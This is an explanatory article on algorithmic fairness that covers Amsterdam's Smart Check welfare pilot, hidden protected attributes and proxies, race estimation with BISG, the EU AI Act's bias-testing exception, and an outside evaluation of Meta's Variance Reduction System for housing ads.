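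Smart Check flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although its main purpose was to flag fewer. The proportion of flagged applications that deserved scrutiny barely changed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. Both biases had reversed since the first model's test.

The evidence is limited, partly because accounts of the pilot conflict. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with no simultaneous comparison, but the joint investigation describes a human reviewing the same applications. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results, including the split between training and test data, when it reran them for the journalists.

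Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in seven. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be a poor explanation for the same 22% gap.

### Why the model flagged too many people

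Investigations probably rose because the model was trained on data with too many "investigation-worthy" cases, so it scored beneficiaries too high. More than half of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

If 7% of live applicants really were investigation-worthy and nothing else had changed, a score of 0.56 would have meant only about a 9% chance that an applicant was investigation-worthy. In a population where half the people have the outcome, that score means odds of 1.27 to 1. Adjusting for a 7% base rate means multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93, which gives about 0.1 to 1. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The true base rate is unknown, because the 7% counts the people caseworkers flagged, not those who were actually investigation-worthy. Still, Lighthouse concludes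 that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

### Why the bias reversed

The reversal is harder to explain, and Lighthouse does not claim to have found its cause. An obvious candidate is the same change in base rates. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) covers the case where base rates change within groups but people with a given outcome otherwise look the same as before. A model's true and false positive rates then stay the same, so a model that satisfies equalised odds in training also satisfies it in use. Its selection rates and predictive values change, however. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model cannot keep selection rates equal after such a change unless the groups' base rates change in a particular proportion.

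The false positive share contains the factor 1 − p, so it also shifts with the base rate, but in the wrong direction to explain the pilot. The model above that wrongly flags 14% of each group has false positive rates of 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch ones. If the base rate falls to 5% in both groups, the false positive shares become 25% and 33%. The gap reopens against non-Dutch applicants, as before the correction. With a Dutch base rate of 5%, the gap would reverse only if the non-Dutch base rate were above 28%. So if the corrected model had equalised the shares on cases like those in the table, changed base rates alone are an unlikely cause of the pilot's result.

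Another possibility is that the training cases differed from ordinary applicants with the same label. Smart Check was trained on data about people the city had already chosen to investigate, so most of the blameless people in that data had looked suspicious to someone.

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows how this kind of selection can defeat a fairness constraint. The result concerns whose outcomes enter the data and holds even if every recorded label is correct. In an invented example of the mechanism, two groups each contain 1,000 innocent people with the same spread of risk scores, but police stop people in group B on weaker grounds.

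| Innocent people | High score | Medium score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living in the city, each group | 100 | 200 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Stopped, group A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Stopped, group B | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

A model that flags only high scores flags 50% of the innocent people stopped in group A and 25% of those stopped in group B, so on these records it looks biased against A. A designer who wants equal rates can lower B's threshold to include medium scores, which raises B's rate to 50%. Across the city, however, this "fair" rule flags 10% of innocent people in A and 30% in B, while the unconstrained rule would have flagged 10% of each. Because police used to stop people in group B too readily, they now face a stricter rule.

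Kallus and Zhou tested this on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, then set thresholds so that, among people stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. To estimate its effect on the whole city, they gave more weight to records from groups and precincts where police had stopped few people relative to the population. Citywide, the model would still target 11% of innocent non-Hispanic white people, but 14% to 15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within each precinct and race, the people stopped resemble the people not stopped. An institution that holds data on everyone it will judge, even if it doesn't know their outcomes, can use the same weighting to set fairer thresholds.

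Amsterdam's results fit this pattern in one respect, since the pilot was biased against Dutch applicants. The city's caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. If they had investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, a correction fitted to those investigations could have been too harsh on Dutch applicants in general. This explanation remains a conjecture. The city had also tested the model on recent applications, and checking it would require individual records, which European data protection law prevented the city from sharing.

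The labels offer another possible explanation. In the pilot, a false positive was an application that the model flagged but staff then judged not worth investigating. A change in how staff judged different groups would therefore look the same as a change in the model's bias, and the totals the city released cannot separate the two.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

A label can be recorded accurately for everyone and still be the wrong one to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The model did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and the health systems treated high predicted cost as high need.

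The model was fair when judged on costs, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But it was unfair when judged on health, because at the score where the system automatically picked patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care, so a model that predicts costs accurately will understate their needs.

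A fairness constraint that uses the same label cannot correct this. The scores were already roughly calibrated by race, so requiring calibration would have changed little. Constraining a different fairness measure could do harm, as equalising false negative rates did in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' simulation.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated the bias's effect on selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the last patients selected from each race were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three new models on the same features, again without race, and changed only the label.

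| Label | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. With the model trained on conditions, the programme would also capture more illness and less spending.

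The model's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the existing features and training procedure and added no fairness constraint. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, although the 84% figure comes from the company's data rather than from a programme that had used the new score to enrol patients.

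The repair was possible because the records contained a second measure of need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a method for comparing candidate labels to the same health-cost data, and needed only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased label. Smart Check's label was an official's judgement, so an equivalent check would need independent evidence of which applications contained serious errors.

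### Fairness in a changing population

Even with sound labels and a representative sample, data describe only the period in which they were collected. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff used a commercial search platform to draw up shortlists. Between September 2017 and September 2022, the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. Audits of the agency based only on 2017 or only on 2022 would therefore have reached different verdicts. A quarter of the records lacked the candidate's gender, so the exact figures are uncertain.

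Researchers have proposed training methods that anticipate such changes. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) argues that earlier methods handle only particular kinds of change or require the designer to know the future population. It proposes training a model whose behaviour stays stable when the mix of groups varies, with a guarantee that covers any mix. That would help an agency whose share of migrant applicants is rising, but it would not by itself cover Amsterdam's problem, where applicants within each group may have differed from the people in the training data.

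### The decision to stop

Before the pilot, the city claimed on the *Researchworthiness* page of the national Algorithm Register that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it selects applications better than staff do. The page now lists the model as out of use but still includes both claims.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said afterwards that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team did not think this was reason enough to abandon the model and wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later explained that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. The city estimates it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Bodaar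 said Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project from the start. The city dropped age and several other variables in response to its objections, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This objection would apply even if the model's error rates were the same for every group. De Zwart similarly argues that the city should not judge people by such predictions at all, and suggests building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

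Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, draws a different lesson from the pilot, because stopping it returned applicants to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why officials hold a model to a higher standard than the people it would replace, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates but does not see that as an argument for the model. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

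## What happens when protected attributes are hidden

Amsterdam left gender, nationality and age out of Smart Check, and the model still treated groups differently. Leaving out protected attributes, which researchers call "unawareness" or "fairness through blindness", is the simplest safeguard. But a system with no access to race can still discriminate by race, contrary to what many people assume, because the remaining data usually contain proxies for it. An institution that has no record of race also struggles to find out how it treats people of different races.

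### How a model rebuilds a deleted attribute

A hypothetical employer has records of 1,600 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Three quarters of group A live in the north of the city, and three quarters of group B live in the south. Three quarters of group A went to one college, and three quarters of group B went to another. Within each group, address and college are unrelated.

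| Applicants | Group A | Group B | Share in group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, first college | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| North, second college | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| South, first college | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| South, second college | 50 | 450 | 10% |

Either variable alone predicts a person's group with 75% certainty, or odds of 3 to 1. When both point to the same group, as they do for 1,000 of the 1,600 applicants, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, or 90%. A third variable of the same strength that also agreed would raise the odds to 27 to 1, or 96%, and large commercial models can have thousands of inputs.

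The model does this without any instruction to look for groups. Suppose managers used to interview 60% of group A and 30% of group B, wherever they lived or studied. A model trained to predict those interviews will use address and college because they reveal the group. If 90% of northerners from the first college belong to group A, the model gives them a 57% chance of an interview (90% × 60% + 10% × 30%). It gives southerners from the second college 33% and everyone else 45%. If the employer interviews everyone above 50%, it interviews 56% of group A and 6% of group B. A model that knew each person's group would have selected all of A and none of B. Hiding the group therefore halves the gap to 50 percentage points, which is still wider than the managers' gap of 30.

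Checking variables one at a time may miss proxies that work only in combination. If groups A and B were each split evenly between north and south, and A's northerners and B's southerners all went to one college while everyone else went to another, neither region nor college alone would indicate a person's group, but the two together would determine it. A flexible model can learn such a combination.

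*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that hiding a protected attribute can also leave a bank and both groups of applicants worse off when the same variable means different things in different groups. Suppose that two thirds of group A's frequent job-changers repay their loans but only one third of its other members do, and that the pattern is reversed in group B. A bank that requires at least a 60% chance of repayment can find good borrowers in both groups if it knows each applicant's group. If it doesn't, and the groups are the same size and change jobs equally often, it would estimate a 50% chance for everyone and lend to nobody. The paper also cites insurance, where the gap between men's and women's premiums grew after a push to ignore gender.

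### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

A legal settlement gave researchers a rare chance to test the effect of hiding protected attributes from a large commercial system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let advertisers upload a list of people and reach other users who shared "common qualities" with them. After the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued over housing discrimination, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to build a separate version for housing, credit and job ads. This version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, postcode and "interested in" profile field.

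Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019). They used public voter records to build lists of 10,000 people with a known mix of genders, ages or races, and gave each list to both tools. For gender and age, they ran the same generic ad to both resulting audiences and recorded who saw it. Facebook does not report the race of an ad's viewers, so for race they estimated how many people from two much larger lists, one of Black and one of white North Carolina voters, were in each audience.

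| Uploaded list | What the researchers measured | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women among the ad's viewers | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men among the ad's viewers | over 99% | over 95% |
| All Black | Share of the large Black list in the audience | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| All Black | Share of the large white list in the audience | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| All white | Share of the large white list in the audience | 42.0% | 35.8% |
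| All white | Share of the large Black list in the audience | 16.9% | 10.4% |

The age results were similar. With either tool, a list of 18- to 24-year-olds produced viewers with an average age of about 22. The evidence on race is weaker, because most people in the audiences were on neither voter list. When the researchers repeated the race test with 20 separate lists for each race, the skew persisted but was slightly smaller with the Special Ad tool.

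They also acted as an employer who wants to recruit people like its current staff. Using generated email addresses, they built a list of about 11,000 Facebook employees, created a Special Ad audience from it, and ran a job ad to that audience. Men made up 88% of the viewers, compared with 54% for an audience built from random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%.

The tool matched people by their online behaviour, which differs by gender, age and race. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, but their audit is strong evidence that removing a few profile fields does little when a system has so much other data. It is also relevant to a rule that the US housing department proposed in August 2019, which would have helped defendants answer a discrimination claim by showing that none of their model's inputs was a close proxy for a protected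 attribute. Even a balanced audience would not have ensured balanced delivery, because Facebook also chooses which members of an audience see each ad. It showed an ad for supermarket jobs to a group that was 72% women and an ad for AI jobs to a group that was 66% men, although both ads targeted the same roughly balanced audience.

### Anonymous CVs in France

Employers can hide protected attributes from human recruiters too. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a French programme in which the public employment service removed identifying details from CVs. Firms chose whether to take part, and the service randomly sent each participating firm either anonymous CVs or ones with names. Firms that received anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

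Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the firms volunteered, and if most of them already treated minority candidates well, hiding names took away an advantage those candidates had. The second is that recruiters give less weight to bad signals when they know a candidate belongs to a minority. A recruiter might forgive a year of unemployment in someone who probably faced discrimination, but hold it against an anonymous candidate. The blind bank had the same problem, because the same fact can mean different things for different groups.

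Random assignment makes this good evidence about the firms that took part. It is much weaker evidence about the firms that refused, and anonymity might have helped most at some of those.

### Testing for gaps without the data

Amsterdam could at least discover its model's bias, because it knew applicants' gender and nationality. Many US lenders lack such data on race. US credit rules known as Regulation B generally bar lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, guidance from the FDIC, a US bank regulator. The main exception is mortgages, for which lenders must record race and sex for monitoring. In 2003, the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* rule kept the ban for other loans but let lenders collect the data to test their own compliance.

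Credit card and car loan companies must therefore avoid racial discrimination, usually without knowing anyone's race. A 2010 law, however, requires small-business lenders to collect data on applicants, including whether women or minorities own the business. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has set January 2028 as the compliance date.

Lenders now have less legal reason to look for gaps. The CFPB's removal of disparate impact from Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). A lender that hides race and does not deliberately use proxies now faces little legal risk under that regulation if proxies preserve a gap. Rouzer notes that the change also prohibits some credit programmes designed to reduce documented racial disparities. A second lawsuit challenged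 the change in October, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### Estimating race from surname and address

When regulators and lenders want to measure racial gaps without data on race, they often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Meta also uses it for its advertising system. The method combines two proxies in the same way as the hiring model above, using census data and assuming that surname and address are unrelated within each race:

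P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 30% of people with a particular surname are Black and 70% are white. If a Black American is five times as likely as a white American to live in a certain neighbourhood, the odds that a resident with this surname is Black are 3/7 × 5, or about 2.1 to 1, which is a probability of 68%.

The CFPB used this method to support a $98 million penalty against a car-loan company. Critics objected that it seemed to exaggerate racial gaps, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why. Analysts usually assign a person to a race if the probability that they belong to it exceeds a cutoff, and discard everyone else. In the paper's example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one, whatever their race.

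| | Group A | Group B | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood | 70 | 30 | 100% |
| Poor neighbourhood | 30 | 70 | 0% |

The lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An analyst who knows only the addresses and uses a 50% cutoff puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood in A and everyone in the poor one in B, which makes the estimated gap 100 points. The mistakes are not random, because the members of B misclassified as A are exactly the ones who got loans.

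Chen and colleagues propose counting people fractionally instead. Each applicant from the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B, which gives the correct gap of 40 points here. But this method has a blind spot of its own. For each group, its error is

estimated approval rate − true approval rate = −(average covariance between membership and approval within neighbourhoods) / (group's share of applicants)

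The covariance is positive when members of the group are approved more often than their neighbours from the other group. If a lender approves every member of A and nobody from B, the covariance for A is 0.21 in each neighbourhood. Because A makes up half the applicants, the estimate for A is 42 points too low. The estimate for B is 42 points too high, so the true gap of 100 points shrinks to 16. Fractional counting therefore understates the most blatant kind of discrimination, in which a lender treats neighbours differently because of their race.

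Both errors appeared in real data. Chen and colleagues used location alone to estimate applicants' race in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the actual race. The cutoff method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while fractional counting understated them. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% worsened the overstatement and increased the share of applicants with no assigned race from 6.5% to 63%. The public records had no surnames, so the full method's errors may differ in size.

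*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies alone generally cannot determine the true gap, so a better formula would not solve the problem. The lender that approves only group A makes 70 loans in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one. It would make the same number in each if it approved 40 members of A and all 30 members of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 30 members of B in the poor one. Group B would then have the higher approval rate, 60% to 40%. An analyst who sees only addresses and decisions cannot tell whether the gap is 100 points against B or 20 points in its favour.

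### The privacy case and the replies to it

Asking people their race would give better estimates, but a lender that holds this data can misuse it, hackers can steal it, and a later management or government can find new uses for it. People most exposed to discrimination have the most to lose. Estimating race does not avoid the problem, because it labels people without asking them, and sometimes wrongly.

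These objections are strongest when the decision-maker holds the data, so a trusted third party could hold it instead. The lender would send the third party a list of applicants and decisions, and the third party would match them to its own records of race and return only the approval rate for each group. A national statistical office could do this with census records, without asking anyone new questions, if its census covers the attribute.

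With secure computation, no single organisation needs to know an applicant's race. Each applicant's group is coded as 1 or 0, and the applicant's device splits that digit into two random-looking numbers that add up to it once any thousands are dropped. One number goes to the lender and the other to a regulator.

| Approved applicant | In group B? | Lender's number | Regulator's number |
|---|---|---|---|
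| First | 1 | 734 | 267 |
| Second | 0 | 512 | 488 |
| Third | 1 | 89 | 912 |
| Total, ignoring thousands | 2 | 335 | 667 |

Neither the lender nor the regulator can learn anything about an individual from its own column. Their totals add up to 1,002, and dropping the thousand leaves 2, so two of the approved applicants belong to group B. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) takes a less demanding approach, estimating each group's share of the approved and refused applicants without classifying individuals.

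These replies weaken the privacy objection but don't remove it. Secure computation still depends on applicants answering truthfully and on the lender and regulator not pooling their numbers. Even then, a total for a very small group can reveal information about individuals.

### The EU's exception for bias detection

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so it is legally easier to test for gaps between men and women than between ethnic groups. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally contained an exception that allowed providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to use special-category data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits.

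The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old exception was due to apply. Article 4a covers providers of all AI systems and models, as well as deployers, such as a bank or city that uses a system someone else built. The European Commission had wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The National Law Review reports that the EU's privacy regulators objected in January, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that legislators restored the stricter test.

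An institution that relies on Article 4a must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must restrict reuse and access, document why it needed the data, and keep the data from other parties. This last condition protects privacy but makes it hard for a bank to share its ethnicity records with an outside auditor. General data protection law still applies. A separate proposal to amend the EU's data and privacy rules was still going through the legislature in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

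The exception permits testing but does not require it. For hiring, credit and benefits systems, the AI Act's duty to examine training data for bias was due to apply from August 2026, but the omnibus postponed it to December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Institutions must also delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends. A city that had corrected an ethnic bias and deleted the data would have to collect it again to detect a reversal like the one in Amsterdam's pilot.

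## Meeting a fairness target while giving people less: Meta's advertising system

When Facebook hid protected attributes from its audience tool, the audiences stayed almost as skewed as before. Its parent company, Meta, later tried the opposite, measuring the sex and race of the people who see an ad and correcting the imbalance.

In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta, accusing it of discriminating in housing ads by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, and announced a settlement the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which it launched for US housing ads in January 2023.

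In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain how VRS works and test it from the outside. They find that it does what the settlement requires but reduces the number of people ads reach.

### How the system adjusts an audience

Whenever a Facebook or Instagram user is about to see an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

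total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta bids for them. If Meta predicts that women are more likely than men to click on an ad, the ad can reach mostly women even though the advertiser aimed it at everyone.

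VRS compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio starts with everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any ad on Meta. It is the group's share of all the ad impressions those people received over the past 30 days, where an impression is one showing of an ad to one user. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the ad in question. The settlement defines the gap between them as the "variance", which is unrelated to variance in statistics:

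variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Here is an invented example for sex.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the eligible audience | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Impressions of all ads in 30 days | 1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Eligible ratio | 60% | 40% |
| Impressions of this ad | 1,500 | 500 |
| Delivery ratio | 75% | 25% |

The variance is ½ × (15% + 15%), or 15%. To match the eligible ratio, Meta would have to move 300 of the ad's 2,000 impressions (15%) from women to men. Even then, women would see the ad more often than men, because women use the platform more. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, argues that a fairness target should not depend on past ad delivery in this way.

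Meta calculates the variance for race separately, using four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other). Users state their own sex, but Meta uses the BISG method to estimate their race from their surname and address.

To reduce the variance, VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win. Suppose Meta bids 10 for the ad above, gives it a quality score of 0.05, and predicts a 3% chance of a click from one woman and a 2% chance from one man. The ad's total value is 0.35 for her and 0.25 for him. If the best rival ad is worth 0.28 in both auctions, only the woman sees the ad. VRS could raise the bid for the man to 12, which lifts his total to 0.29 and wins his auction. Or it could cut the bid for the woman to 7, which lowers her total to 0.26 and loses hers. Both changes reduce the variance, but only the first shows the ad to someone new.

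A machine-learning model chooses whether to adjust each bid up or down. It receives the latest variance, with some noise added for privacy, and a numerical summary of the user. Because the model doesn't receive the user's sex or race, VRS has to correct skews using proxies for them in the summary, and proxies of this kind can also cause skews.

### The official targets

The settlement does not require every ad to have a balanced audience. It sets targets for "coverage", the share of housing ads whose variance stays within 5% or 10%. The consultancy Guidehouse checks whether Meta meets them. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions from May to August 2024:

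| Variance limit | Target | Share of ads within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. The targets were lower in the first reporting period, when 72.2% of the larger ads had to stay within 10% for race. Guidehouse found that 77.2% did.

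Guidehouse calculated the 2024 figures from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. Using artificial data, it also found that the results depend on the probability cutoff Meta uses to assign people to a race, and that privacy noise and small samples can shift them, but it concluded that none of this changed its verdict. These checks are good evidence that Meta did the sums correctly, but weaker evidence that the underlying totals were right, because Guidehouse runs no test ads. Guidehouse also receives no information about costs, so its reports cannot show what advertisers paid for the improvement.

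### What the targets do not count

The variance formula counts impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, the variance is zero and the ad passes. If the formula used reach, which is the number of different people who see the ad, the audience would be 99% male and the variance would be 49%. They recommend using reach.

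Coverage has a similar flaw, because an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. The 81% target lets Meta leave 19% of ads outside the limit, and Meta can choose which ones. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. Under the 61% target for the stricter race limit, Meta could exempt the largest 39% of ads, which accounted for 90.3%. These figures assume that housing ads vary in size as political ads do, and they are not evidence that Meta has exempted its largest ads. Separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns would close the loophole.

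The targets also permit levelling down, because the settlement does not require the total number of impressions to stay the same. In the worked example, Meta could halve women's impressions from 1,500 to 750 and leave men's at 500. Women would then receive 60% of impressions and men 40%, which would bring the variance to zero.

The remedy is also much narrower than the complaint. The Justice Department alleged discrimination on seven grounds, but VRS measures only sex and race. Ebadolahi points out that VRS does not protect people from discrimination by other characteristics, such as disability or national origin, or by a combination of characteristics. An ad shown only to Black men and white women could pass the tests for both sex and race, as the loans did in the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering.

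### Running the same ad with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which activates VRS, and once without the label. Because Meta may reject housing ads that lack the label, the researchers used six ads for other things: a hair product, golf, insurance, a financial product and, in two ads, universities. They expected the hair ad to reach mostly Black women and the golf ad to reach mostly white men.

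Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The two versions of an ad went to separate audiences so they would not compete with each other. Each version ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received at least 1,100 impressions. Meta does not report viewers' race, so for the race tests the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then used viewers' locations to infer their race. Six ads, two attributes and three repetitions made 36 pairs.

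In all 18 race tests, VRS reduced the variance from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. The variance for sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without VRS.

These results depend on an estimate of the eligible ratio, which outsiders cannot see. Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average delivery ratio of their own VRS ads, which was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female. This is partly circular, since ads will tend to be close to their own average. But when the researchers uploaded each group's names separately as a check, the results were almost the same. Meta matched more white voters and women to accounts, and the matched audiences were 43% Black and 45% male. Circularity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

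On average, VRS also reduced an ad's reach by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because an advertiser who reaches 10% fewer people on a fixed budget pays about 11% more per person.

Imana and colleagues broke down the hair ad's six pairs by group to see who lost exposure. In four pairs, both groups lost exposure under VRS, and in a fifth, one group lost a lot without a corresponding gain for the other. But three of the four pairs where both lost were tests of sex. Only one of the three race tests, where VRS had most to correct, showed a loss for both Black and white users. The fall in average reach across all 36 pairs is stronger evidence than this breakdown, which covers a single ad chosen because its audience was likely to be skewed.

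The experiment has other limits. A one-day, $20 campaign may behave differently from a large one that runs for weeks, especially since VRS took a few hours to have any effect. Because the two versions of each ad had different audiences, they faced different competition from other advertisers, and three repetitions only partly solve this problem. The comparison relies on the housing label affecting delivery only through VRS. None of the ads was for housing, so the size of the effect on real housing ads is uncertain.

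### Weaker results for job and credit ads

Meta extended VRS to US job and credit ads in 2023, although the settlement did not require it to. Imana and colleagues reran the hair ad under the job and credit labels, with three audiences for each.

| Label on the hair ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

With an eligible ratio of about 42%, the job and credit versions still had a variance above 10%, not much lower than without VRS. One ad is a small sample, but the contrast with the housing label was large and appeared with every audience. Meta has not published coverage targets for these ads, so it may tolerate more variance where no court enforces a limit.

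### A simpler alternative

Imana and colleagues tested whether some loss of reach is unavoidable, since any constraint pushes Meta away from impressions it would otherwise have bought. They used a much simpler method than VRS, dividing a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They then compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under VRS.

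In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more Black users, more white users, more women and more men than VRS did, and so cost less per person. Much of the loss under VRS must therefore come from Meta's design rather than from the goal of a balanced audience. However, the comparison does not show that an audience can be balanced without any loss, because it did not include an ordinary campaign.

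Equal budgets for women and men do not guarantee equal impressions. If showing an ad to a woman costs one and a half times as much as showing it to a man, equal spending produces an audience that is 40% female. A split campaign could therefore reach more people than VRS and still exceed the settlement's variance limit, unless someone adjusted the budgets.

Most advertisers could not use the method themselves, because they rarely know their audience's race and Meta does not let them target US housing, job or credit ads by age, sex or postcode. Meta would have to split the budgets for them, using the same race estimates that VRS uses. The number of campaigns also doubles with each additional yes-or-no characteristic. Still, advertisers could easily understand where their money went, whereas Meta does not tell them how VRS changes their bids or costs.

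### Meta's account and the system's status

Meta's claims for VRS are fairly modest. Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, says in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that VRS makes the audience that sees an ad more closely resemble the eligible audience. The outside test supports this for ads with the housing label. Austin does not claim that more people will see the ads. He acknowledges that approaches to fairness in advertising are still evolving, but argues that Meta cannot wait for a consensus before acting.

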